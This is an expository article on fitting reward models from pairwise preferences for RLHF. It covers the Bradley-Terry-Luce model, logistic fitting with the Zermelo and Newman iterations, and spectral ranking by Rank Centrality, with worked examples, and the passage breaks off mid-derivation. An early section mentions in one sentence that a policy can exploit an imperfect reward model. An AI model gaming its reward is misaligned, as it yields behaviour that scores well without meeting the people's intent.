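# Spectral methods and logistic fitting for estimating reward models from pairwise preferences

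## From pairwise choices to scores

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an output of an AI system, usually a language model's response to a prompt, so that outputs people prefer receive higher scores. It is trained on choices in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one. Turning many such choices into a single scale of scores is an old statistical problem that also arises in rating chess players and studying consumers' tastes. Two widely studied methods are logistic fitting, which treats the problem as a regression on wins and losses, and the spectral method, which derives the scores from a random walk among the items.

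### Why people compare instead of grading

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. Errors in the scores therefore carry over into the finished system. The policy can exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

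Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, although a grade from 0 to 100 would seem to hold more information than a comparison, which yields at most one bit. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they therefore asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips.

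The most direct test of whether to ask people for comparisons or scores is *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). It reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people to either give numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons by ordering consecutive answers. Direct comparisons took less time and contained fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers. Advertising taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means that people disagreed with one another, and the rates were 29% and 31%. If people compared two items by first grading each in their heads, the converted numbers should have contained about as few errors as the direct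 comparisons.

A pairwise comparison can be less noisy than a direct numerical score, but it also carries less information. In the models that Shah and colleagues analysed, the final error depends on the number of items and judgements in the same way under both methods, so comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough.

Recent studies of subjective material also suggest that people judge more consistently when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' rank correlation with the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they graded. The graders also used the five-point scale very differently. One gave a 1 or 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports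 almost perfect agreement on comparisons and lower consistency on direct ratings.

But comparisons differ from grades in more than how noisy they are. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two language-model responses side by side, and the resulting order was inconsistent with separately collected scores in 58% of 500 cases. The study attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore reflects the qualities people attend to when comparing.

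### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Both estimation methods usually start from the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, named after Ralph Bradley, Milton Terry and Duncan Luce. It gives each item i a positive strength w_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. It is often easier to work with the score s_i, the natural logarithm of the strength, which can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_i gives

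P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) = σ(s_i − s_j),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.10 and 0, and σ(1.10) is again 0.75.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant c to every score leaves the probability unchanged, because (s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j. Scores of 6.10 and 5 give the same 0.75. In terms of strengths, the shift multiplies every w by the same factor, which cancels from the fraction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero of the scale, however many there are, and analysts set it by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to a mean of zero for this reason. This also means that a high score does not show that a response is good. Lambert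 points out that the response an annotator chooses may only be less wrong than the alternative.

The model is also restrictive. The ratio w_i / w_j equals the odds that i beats j, so odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this restriction by counting free parameters. A table of preference probabilities for n items has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the BTL model has n − 1 free scores. For 100 items, that is 4,950 entries but only 99 scores. No BTL scores can represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors, in which each item usually beats the next. When no set of scores reproduces the true probabilities, the problem is called misspecification.

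### Scoring a list and learning a function

Two tasks use this formula. In item scoring, each item on a fixed list has its own free score. Fang and colleagues give the example of ranking language models, where people vote between responses from two models and the analyst estimates one score per model. These scores cover only the models on the list.

A reward model in RLHF has to score text that the policy has not yet written. The task is then to learn a function r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, with

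P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

In the common design that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model converts a prompt and response into numerical features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and a final layer computes a score as their weighted sum. All responses share the same weights, so fitting a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of others, including responses nobody has compared. Training adjusts these weights, and usually the language model too, by logistic fitting. Much of the theory of accuracy concerns scoring a fixed list of items. Its guarantees do not automatically hold for a learned function, whose errors depend on both the number of comparisons and how well the features describe the text.

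### The comparison graph

The accuracy of item scores depends on which pairs people compared and how many comparisons they made. The comparison graph records both. Its nodes are the items, and an edge joins any two items that someone compared, weighted by the number of times they were compared.

The graph Laplacian Λ records the comparison counts in a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the total number of comparisons involving an item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two items. If people compare each pair among A, B and C ten times, the rows of Λ are (20, −10, −10), (−10, 20, −10) and (−10, −10, 20). The matrix is useful because, for any list of numbers v, the product vᵀΛv equals the sum over all pairs of (number of comparisons) × (v_i − v_j)². If v lists the errors in a set of estimated scores, this sum measures how far the errors distort the score differences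 between items that people compared. It is zero when all the errors are equal, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

The spectral gap is the second-smallest eigenvalue of Λ. It is the smallest value that vᵀΛv can take when the entries of v sum to zero and their squares sum to one. If the gap is small, some pattern of errors would barely change the tested differences, so the data constrain that pattern weakly. In the triangle just described, the gap is 30. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) divides the Laplacian by the total number of comparisons, which would make the gap 1, and the number of comparisons appears separately in its formulas.

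The effective resistance between two items is the resistance between their nodes when each comparison is treated as a wire with a resistance of one unit. In the triangle, the ten parallel wires between A and B have a conductance of 10. The path through C consists of two bundles of ten wires in series, so its conductance is 5. The total conductance is 15, so the effective resistance is 1/15. The path through C counts because results against a common opponent are indirect evidence about A and B.

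*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proved that, with many comparisons per pair, the relative error in the strengths scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) showed that logistic fitting, given enough data, reaches the classical lower limit on each item's error. This limit can also be written in terms of effective resistances. As a rule of thumb, the standard deviation of the estimated score difference between two evenly matched items is about twice the square root of the effective resistance between them.

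The table applies these measures to four ways of spending thirty comparisons on three items.

| Comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | Spectral gap | Resistance A to B | Resistance A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 29, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.034 | 1.034 |
| 30, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.033 | infinite |

Reassigning the A–C comparisons equally to A–B and B–C leaves the A–B score difference as precisely estimated as before, but doubles the resistance between A and C. By the rule of thumb, the standard deviation of the A–C score difference rises from 0.52 to 0.73. If only one comparison links C to the others, its score is almost unknown.

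In the last row, nobody has compared C with anything, so the graph has two unconnected parts. Each observed result depends only on the difference between two scores in the same part. Adding 100 to every score in one part doesn't change the probability of any result, so the data can't show how scores in one part compare with scores in the other. More comparisons within a part don't help. Theorems on item scoring therefore assume a connected graph.

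Preference data for RLHF are unconnected across prompts because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. Fitting a separate score to each response therefore cannot place an answer about cooking and an answer about law on one scale. A learned reward function scores both because it uses the same weights for all prompts, but the comparisons only provide evidence about differences within a prompt. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt x to r(x, y) would leave every preference probability unchanged.

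### Two ways to measure error

Once true and estimated scores share a zero, we can summarise the distance between them in more than one way. The average error is the root-mean-square error over all items, and the per-item error is the largest error on any single item. Suppose an estimate gets 198 of 200 scores exactly right but puts one a full unit too high and another a full unit too low. The average error is √(2/200) = 0.1, while the per-item error is 1. The average error may be the relevant summary of general quality, but it can mislead badly when the goal is to choose the best item, because picking the highest score will tend to select the overrated one.

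Published bounds also use other error measures. Shah and colleagues bound the sum of squared errors, which is n times the square of the average error, and the Laplacian-weighted sum vᵀΛv, which is suited to predicting new comparisons. Hendrickx and colleagues measure the angle between the true and estimated lists of strengths. Rates from different papers can be compared only after they are converted to the same error measure.

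All of these errors grow with the dynamic range, the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. An item that leads another by 5 wins 99.3% of their comparisons, so it wins ten out of ten about 94% of the time. A lead of 10 produces nearly the same record, so ten comparisons usually can't distinguish the two leads.

### Three responses and thirty comparisons

A small data set is enough to show the two estimation methods at work. Annotators compare three responses to one prompt, ten times per pair, with these results:

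| Pair | Wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 to 3 | 2.33 |
| B against C | 8 to 2 | 4.00 |
| A against C | 6 to 4 | 1.50 |

No set of BTL strengths reproduces these frequencies. The odds of A over B and of B over C multiply to 9.33, so under the model A would beat C about nine times in ten, but A won only six of their ten comparisons. The frequencies also violate strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition that every BTL model satisfies. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, here 80%. These violations do not prove that the model is misspecified. With ten comparisons per pair, an observed frequency can easily differ from the true probability by 0.15, and thirty results are too few to distinguish chance from a real departure from the model.

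Any estimator has to compromise between the three rows. The two methods would have returned identical strengths if the frequencies had fitted the model exactly, but here they compromise differently. Logistic fitting chooses the scores that make the thirty observed results most probable. The spectral method sets up a random walk that moves from each response towards the responses that beat it, and uses the long-run share of time the walk spends at each response as that response's strength.

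## Logistic fitting, from Zermelo in 1929 to current algorithms

Ernst Zermelo published the model and a way to fit it in a 1929 paper on evaluating tournaments. He called the strengths *Spielstärken* (playing strengths) and chose the values that made the recorded results most probable. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. Zermelo's procedure is still the standard way to fit it, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022), although faster procedures now exist.

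### A logistic regression on score differences

Let k_ij be the number of times item i beat item j, and let m_ij = k_ij + k_ji be the number of times they met. If the results are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single results. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

ℓ(s) = Σ k_ij log σ(s_i − s_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Logistic fitting picks the scores that maximise ℓ.

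Fitting the scores is ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison between i and j is a row of data with one feature per item: +1 for i, −1 for j and 0 for every other item. The outcome is 1 if i won and 0 if j won. The regression coefficients are the scores, so the weighted sum of the features is s_i − s_j. In the three-response example, a comparison of A with B has the row (1, −1, 0). Standard regression software can fit the model once the analyst drops the intercept and fixes the zero point of the scores. The usual loss for training a neural reward model has the same form, with the network's output r(x, y) replacing the separate score for each item.

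The log-likelihood is concave, which means that it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. To see why, take the function log σ(t). Its slope is 1 − σ(t), which falls steadily as t rises, so the curve bends downwards everywhere. It still does so when t is a difference of scores, and a sum of such functions is concave too. If all the scores move in a direction v, the second derivative of ℓ is

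−Σ m_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij)(v_i − v_j)²,

summed over pairs, where p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j). This is the Laplacian sum vᵀΛv with a minus sign and a weight of p(1 − p) on each comparison. On a connected graph it is zero only when v moves every score by the same amount, so after fixing the zero there is at most one maximum.

The factor of two in the earlier rule of thumb for standard deviations comes from these weights. An even match has a weight of 1/4, which makes the variance of a score difference four times the effective resistance. A match that one side wins 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01, so it provides roughly 1/25 as much information about the difference as an even match.

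### Expected wins equal observed wins

At the maximum, the slope of ℓ is zero in every score. Each win of i over j adds 1 − p_ij to the slope in s_i, and each loss subtracts p_ij. Together, the results between i and j contribute k_ij(1 − p_ij) − k_ji p_ij, which simplifies to k_ij − m_ij p_ij. Adding up over opponents and setting the total to zero gives one equation per item:

Σ_j k_ij = Σ_j m_ij σ(s_i − s_j).

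The left side is the number of comparisons item i won, and the right side is the number it would win on average if the scores were correct. Logistic fitting therefore finds the scores at which every item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Write T_i for the total wins of item i. Expanding the logarithms in ℓ gives

ℓ(s) = Σ_i T_i s_i − Σ m_ij log(exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)),

where the second sum runs over pairs. The results appear only through the totals T_i. With the comparison counts fixed, the fitted scores therefore depend on how often each item won, and it makes no difference which opponents it beat. Statisticians call such totals sufficient statistics.

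If every pair met equally often, the fitted order is the order of win totals. Otherwise the two orders can differ, because an item that faced strong opponents needs a higher score to account for the same number of wins.

In the three-response example, A won 13 comparisons, B won 11 and C won 6. Let p be the fitted probability that A beats B. A's equation then requires that A beat C with probability 1.3 − p, and B's equation requires that B beat C with probability p + 0.1. Since odds multiply under the BTL model,

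p/(1 − p) × (p + 0.1)/(0.9 − p) = (1.3 − p)/(p − 0.3),

which holds at p ≈ 0.570. The strengths, scaled to sum to one, are 0.471 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.174 for C. The corresponding scores, centred on zero, are 0.43, 0.14 and −0.57.

The following table compares the expected wins with the original results and with two invented data sets that have the same win totals.

| Pair (ten comparisons each) | Expected wins | Original | Invented, orderly | Invented, cyclic |
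|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5.70 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| B over C | 6.70 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| A over C | 7.30 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

All three data sets produce identical scores and the same maximum of ℓ. Yet the fit is within 0.3 wins of every result in the orderly data set, while the majorities in the cyclic one follow the rock-paper-scissors pattern. An analyst therefore cannot detect misspecification from the fitted scores alone, and has to compare expected with observed wins for each pair.

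In the original data, the observed and fitted win counts differ by 1.30 for each pair. A did better than expected against B and worse against C by the same amount, as A's equation requires. A chi-squared test of the fit gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could plausibly explain the differences. The scores are also imprecise. A leads B by 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.54, so these thirty comparisons barely separate the best two responses.

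### When the scores run off to infinity

If A had won all twenty of its comparisons, its equation would require 20 expected wins, but the expected number is always below 20. It is 19.87 with a lead of 5 over both opponents, and 19.999 with a lead of 10. Each increase in A's score makes the data slightly more probable, so ℓ keeps rising and never reaches a maximum.

The same can happen to a group. If A and B each win some of their comparisons with each other but both always beat C, the data determine the difference between A and B, but the gap between them and C grows without limit.

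In 1957, Lester Ford showed that a unique, finite solution exists if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow for each win, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other. This is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, which ignores who won. As Fang and colleagues explain, the condition ensures that ℓ eventually falls in every direction that changes the score differences, so the maximum cannot lie at infinity.

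Failures become rare as each pair is compared more often. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, bound the probability of failure on a connected graph by n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L, where L is the smallest number of comparisons on any compared pair and κ is the largest ratio between two strengths. For three items and κ = 3, the bound is 34% with ten comparisons per pair and 0.1% with thirty. The actual risk is lower because the bound counts every one-sided pair as a failure, even though results from other pairs often make the fit possible.

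When preference data are so sparse that each response appears in just one comparison, every response has only wins or only losses. Fitting a separate free score to each response then has no finite solution.

### Penalties and priors

A ridge penalty repairs this by subtracting (λ/2) Σ s_i² from ℓ, with λ > 0, so that extreme scores become costly. The equation for each item changes to

observed wins − expected wins = λ s_i.

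A finite score can now satisfy the equation for an item that won every comparison, because the left side no longer has to be zero. The penalised function has exactly one maximum whatever the results. The penalty also biases the scores towards equality, and this bias grows with λ.

A prior distribution on the scores has a similar effect. Newman assumes that an item's probability of beating an average opponent, with strength 1, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The resulting prior affects the fit in the same way as adding two invented comparisons per item against that opponent, one won and one lost. These extra results link every item to every other, so Ford's condition always holds. If A wins all twenty comparisons and B still beats C by 8 to 2, A's score is about 2.3. The fitted probability that A beats B is 94%, even though B never beat A.

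Neither repair adds evidence about how unconnected items compare. Within each unconnected part of the graph, observed and expected wins have equal totals, so summing the ridge equations over that part shows that its scores must sum to zero. The penalty therefore gives every part the same average score. Software will print a single ranking, but comparisons between parts depend on the penalty.

### Zermelo's iteration

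The equations usually have no closed-form solution, so Zermelo solved them by repetition. In terms of strengths, the equation for item i is T_i = w_i Σ_j m_ij/(w_i + w_j). Dividing by the sum gives the update

new w_i = T_i / Σ_j m_ij/(w_i + w_j).

The procedure starts with any positive strengths, substitutes them into the right side, and uses the results as the next strengths. It repeats this until the values stop changing. The analyst can rescale the strengths after each round.

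With all strengths at 1, the denominator for each response in the example is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10. The first update therefore gives 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6, or 0.433, 0.367 and 0.200 after scaling. In the second round, A's denominator is 10/2.4 + 10/1.9 = 9.43, so its strength rises to 13/9.43 = 1.38. B's falls slightly to 1.09 and C's to 0.54. A's strength rises because the first estimates predict fewer wins for A than the 13 it had.

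David Hunter showed in 2004 that this procedure is an instance of minorisation-maximisation, a general technique that replaces a difficult function with a simpler one lying below it. The difficult part of ℓ is −log(w_i + w_j), which ties two strengths together. If c_i and c_j are the current strengths, then

−log(w_i + w_j) ≥ −log(c_i + c_j) + 1 − (w_i + w_j)/(c_i + c_j),

with equality when the strengths have their current values. Substituting the right side gives a function that touches ℓ at the current point and lies below it elsewhere. Each strength now appears in separate terms, T_i log w_i − w_i Σ_j m_ij/(c_i + c_j), and these are largest exactly at Zermelo's update. Raising the lower function from the point of contact must raise ℓ as well, so no round can make the fit worse.

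### Newman's faster iteration

Zermelo's iteration can take many rounds. Newman rearranged the same equations so that the wins are on one side and the losses on the other:

new w_i = [Σ_j k_ij w_j/(w_i + w_j)] / [Σ_j k_ji/(w_i + w_j)].

The numerator weights each win by the opponent's share of the two strengths, so beating a strong opponent counts for more. The denominator sums over the losses. If an item has never lost, the denominator is zero and its strength becomes infinite in one update, whereas under Zermelo's update it grows toward infinity without reaching it. Newman proved that his iteration, which updates one strength at a time and uses each new value immediately, never lowers ℓ and converges to the same maximum.

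Starting from equal strengths, the two procedures give these values for A, B and C, with Zermelo's updating all strengths together:

| Round | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433, 0.367, 0.200 | 0.427, 0.397, 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.458, 0.363, 0.179 | 0.477, 0.349, 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.466, 0.359, 0.175 | 0.470, 0.355, 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.469, 0.357, 0.175 | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 |
| 7 | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 |

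The difference is much greater on large problems. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's iteration needed 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's needed 12. On 247,531 judgements about which of two photographed people looked older, the number of rounds fell from 911 to 22 and the running time from over eight minutes to 11 seconds. Fitting a record of dominance among 15 wolves took about a minute with Zermelo's iteration and three seconds with Newman's. The smallest gain was on American football data, where the number of rounds fell from 49 to 15. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to contests with more than two participants and reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times.

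A prior can slow both procedures down. On the wolf data, adding Newman's prior raised the number of rounds from 2,410 to 49,200 for Zermelo's iteration and from 145 to 2,200 for Newman's. This is probably because the prior fixes the zero of the scale with only thirty invented comparisons, against 10,382 real ones, so the common level of the scores settles very slowly.

Newton's method, which uses the curvature of ℓ to choose each step, also reaches the same maximum. It is typically fastest when there are few items, but the computation per step grows with the cube of their number. Fang and colleagues note that iterated spectral estimation also reaches the likelihood solution.

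### Why the order of updates matters

Newman had numerical evidence that his iteration was faster, but no proof. Han and colleagues studied its speed near the solution through the convergence factor, the number by which each round eventually multiplies the remaining error. They simulated 500 items with 100 comparisons per compared pair on three kinds of graph. In the first, every pair had the same chance of being compared. In the second, most comparisons were within two clusters, and in the third, most were between two groups. With strengths close together, they found these factors:

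| Graph | Zermelo, all at once | Zermelo, one at a time | Newman, all at once | Newman, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly sampled | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.375 | 0.149 |
| Two clusters | 0.919 | 0.897 | 0.837 | 0.706 |
| Mostly between groups | 0.683 | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

On the evenly sampled graph, Newman's algorithm multiplies the error by 0.149 each round and needs about 8 rounds to shrink it a millionfold. Zermelo's has a factor of 0.659 and needs about 34. When the strengths were spread more widely, Zermelo's factor rose to 0.849, which requires about 85 rounds, while Newman's stayed at 0.149. Clusters slow every version because only a few comparisons carry information about the gap between them.

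Newman's iteration depends on updating one strength at a time, which hardly helps Zermelo's. For example, with only two items, if A beat B by 7 to 3, Newman's formula sets A's new strength to 7/3 of B's and B's to 3/7 of A's. Starting from 1 and 1, updating both together gives 7/3 and 3/7, then 1 and 1 again, and the values alternate forever. Updating A first, then B from A's new value, gives 7/3 and 1, the correct ratio, in a single round.

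The same oscillation can occur whenever every comparison pairs an item from one group with an item from a second group. In one such simulation, the simultaneous version of Newman's iteration failed to converge. The sequential version ran about 17 times faster than Zermelo's iteration when it updated all of one group before the other, and about 7 times faster when it updated the items in random order. Simultaneous updates also diverged on a ring of 20 items in which each item always beat the next.

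Han and colleagues proved that one-at-a-time updates converge near the solution whenever Ford's condition holds. They also proved that Newman's version is the fastest in its family, but only assuming expected results under the BTL model, comparisons only between two groups, and updates that finish one group before starting the other. On general graphs, the advantage has been shown only in experiments, including their tests on monkey dominance, professional tennis and online mathematics exercises.

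## Spectral estimation by Markov chain, 2012 to 2018

Ranking items by the leading eigenvector of a matrix goes back to 1949. The best-known later example is PageRank (1998), which scores a web page by how often someone following links at random would arrive there. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) adapted the idea to the BTL model by designing a random walk among the items. Given exact preference probabilities, the walk spends time at each item in proportion to the item's strength.

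### A walk towards the winners

Let d_max be the largest number of opponents that any item has. From item i, the walk moves to an opponent j with probability

P_ij = (1/d_max) × k_ji/m_ij,

where k_ji/m_ij is the share of their comparisons that j won. With the remaining probability the walk stays at i for another step, which is the self-loop. An item that seldom loses is therefore hard to leave, and an item that often wins is easy to reach.

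In the three-response example, every response has two opponents, so d_max is 2. A lost 3 of its 10 comparisons with B, so the walk moves from A to B with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15. The full set of probabilities is:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Suppose the walk is equally likely to start at any response. After one step, the probabilities of finding it at A, B and C are 0.433, 0.367 and 0.200. After two steps they are 0.470, 0.347 and 0.183, and after three they are 0.482, 0.335 and 0.184. They settle at 0.487, 0.327 and 0.186, the stationary distribution, which another step leaves unchanged. Rank Centrality uses these three numbers as the estimated strengths. They form the leading left eigenvector of P. Each step multiplies the probabilities by P, and repeating this to find the eigenvector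 is called the power method.

### Why the walk recovers the strengths

Suppose that the observed shares equal the true BTL probabilities, so that k_ji/m_ij = w_j/(w_i + w_j). Multiplying the probability of a move from i to j by the strength of i gives

w_i P_ij = (1/d_max) × w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j).

The right side doesn't change when i and j swap places, so w_i P_ij = w_j P_ji, a condition called detailed balance. If the walk is at each item with probability proportional to its strength, it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. For example, if i has strength 3 and j has strength 1, the walk is at i three times as often as at j, but P_ij is a third of P_ji.

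The strengths are therefore stationary. Summing w_i P_ij over all i, including the self-loop at j, gives the same total as summing w_j P_ji, which is w_j because the probabilities of leaving or staying at j sum to one. If the comparison graph is connected, no other distribution is stationary.

The proof requires the same divisor for every item, because the two sides of the balance condition would not match if the divisors differed. The self-loop makes a common divisor possible by absorbing the leftover probability. *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, a 2020 monograph, divides by n instead of d_max, which makes the walk stay longer at each item but does not change the stationary distribution.

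Detailed balance usually fails on real data because of noise. In the example, the walk moves from B to A in 11.5% of all steps and from A to B in 7.3%. The net flow of 4.2% of steps continues from A to C and from C back to B. Arrivals and departures still match at each response, so the walk has a stationary distribution, but it circulates around the triangle. If the frequencies fitted the BTL model exactly, there would be no net circulation.

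### Who beat whom

The two methods give different results on the same thirty comparisons because logistic fitting uses only the win totals. The random walk moves to an item from an opponent more often when it visits that opponent more often, so a win over a strong item adds more to an item's score than a win over a weak one.

The two invented data sets from the logistic fitting discussion, which have the same win totals as the original, show how much this matters.

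| Data set | Logistic fitting (A, B, C) | Rank Centrality (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 | 0.487, 0.327, 0.186 |
| Invented, orderly | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 | 0.475, 0.348, 0.176 |
| Invented, cyclic | 0.471, 0.355, 0.174 | 0.421, 0.405, 0.174 |

In the cyclic set, B beat A seven times out of ten, but Rank Centrality gives them almost equal scores. In the original data, C's four wins over A raise its score, while B's score drops because eight of its eleven wins were against C.

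When the BTL model holds, the win totals are sufficient statistics, so this extra sensitivity to who beat whom only adds noise. The methods produce different approximations when the model is misspecified.

### Items that never lose

If A had won all twenty of its comparisons, the walk would never leave A once it arrived. The stationary distribution would be 1, 0 and 0, so the estimate would not distinguish B from C even though B beat C by 8 to 2. Negahban and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method always produces a solution, but the solution is informative only when the walk can get from every item to every other. This is also Ford's condition for a finite likelihood solution. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (2020) makes the same point and concludes that Rank Centrality gives no useful ranking when comparisons are scarce.

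The repair resembles the priors used in logistic fitting. For each compared pair, the analyst adds ε invented wins to each side before computing the shares, so that no move has zero probability. Negahban and colleagues tried this on the 2002 NASCAR motor-racing season, after converting each race into pairwise results among 83 drivers. Two drivers had each entered only one race and finished fourth, yet plain Rank Centrality ranked them first and second. With ε = 3 they fell to 11th and 12th, and logistic fitting with a ridge penalty placed them 23rd and 24th.

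### The first accuracy guarantee

The analysis of Rank Centrality treats the observed chain as the ideal chain with small errors in its transition probabilities, caused by noise in the results. How far these errors shift the stationary distribution depends on the chain's spectral gap, which is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix in absolute value. A chain with a large gap converges quickly to its stationary distribution from any starting point, and small errors barely change that distribution. If the gap is small, the walk takes a long time to cross between some parts of the graph, and a slight error in the crossing probabilities can shift a large share of its time from one part to another.

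Three steps lead to the theorem. The size of the noise, measured as the largest stretch that the error matrix can apply to a vector, is at most about √(log n/(L d_max)), where L is the number of comparisons per compared pair. The gap of the Rank Centrality chain, after an allowance for noise, is at least

ξ d_min/(κ² d_max).

Here d_min is the smallest number of opponents, κ is the largest ratio between two strengths, and ξ is the spectral gap of a simpler chain that jumps to a random opponent and ignores the results. Dividing the noise by the gap, with another factor of √κ for the unequal strengths, gives the bound:

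relative error ≤ C κ^(5/2) × (d_max/d_min) × (1/ξ) × √(log n/(L d_max)),

with high probability, where C is a constant and L has to be large enough for the gap to survive the noise. The relative error is the root of the summed squared errors in the strengths, divided by the same measure of the true strengths.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per pair halves the error. A poorly connected graph has a small ξ, and since the error grows as 1/ξ, halving ξ quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The error also grows with the degree ratio d_max/d_min, which is large when some items have many more opponents than others. κ is the exponential of the dynamic range, and the required number of comparisons grows as κ⁵, so raising κ from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by 3,125.

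On an evenly sampled graph, all items have about np opponents and ξ stays above a fixed constant, so the bound becomes

relative error ≤ 8C κ^(5/2) × √(log n/(npL)).

The total number of comparisons N is about n²pL/2. If κ stays fixed, the error goes to zero when N grows faster than n log n. No method can succeed with far fewer comparisons, because an evenly sampled graph with fewer than about n log n compared pairs is likely to leave some item uncompared. Negahban and colleagues also proved that, for some set of strengths, every method has a relative error of at least a constant over √(npL). Their guarantee is therefore within a factor of √(log n) of the best possible, apart from its dependence on κ. The same paper has a bound for logistic fitting, with scores restricted to a known range, that also requires about n log n comparisons.

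The theorem is more useful for describing how the error scales than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With C = 8, for which it holds with probability at least 1 − 10/n, it requires 640 log n opponents per item, which is possible only with more than 5,500 items. The error measure also gives more weight to strong items. If a weak item has a true strength of 0.001 and an estimated strength of 0.002, its score is off by 0.69, but the relative error barely changes. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) later gave sharper results for evenly sampled graphs.

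### Simulations and a newspaper poll

Rank Centrality did far better in simulations than its theorem guaranteed. Negahban and colleagues simulated comparisons among 400 items whose strengths differed by a factor of up to 10, with about 60 opponents per item and 32 comparisons per pair. Averaged over 20 runs, the errors of Rank Centrality and logistic fitting were both almost equal to the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical lower limit on the error of unbiased estimators. This remained true when the researchers varied the number of opponents, the comparisons per pair or the spread of strengths.

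Other simple rankings did worse. The Borda count, which scores an item by its overall win rate, kept a positive error however many times each pair was compared, because it does not account for the strength of an item's opponents. Four random-walk methods that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2001 also kept a positive error. One of these, MC3, differs from Rank Centrality only in dividing by each item's own number of opponents instead of d_max.

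With real data there were no true strengths to compare against, so the researchers tested how stable each method's ranking was when comparisons were missing. They took a *Washington Post* poll on who had the worst year in Washington, in which readers had compared all pairs of 67 political figures and groups, and removed pairs at random. The rankings from Rank Centrality and logistic fitting changed less than those from the Borda count and three of the four older walks. This stability is desirable, but it does not show that the rankings are correct.

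### The likelihood equations as a random walk

The 2012 analysis did not explain why a random walk should perform so much like maximum likelihood. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, found the connection by rearranging the likelihood equations. At the maximum, an item's observed wins equal its expected wins:

Σ_j k_ij = Σ_j (k_ij + k_ji) w_i/(w_i + w_j).

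Moving the k_ij terms to the left turns k_ij into k_ij(1 − w_i/(w_i + w_j)), which is k_ij w_j/(w_i + w_j). The equation becomes

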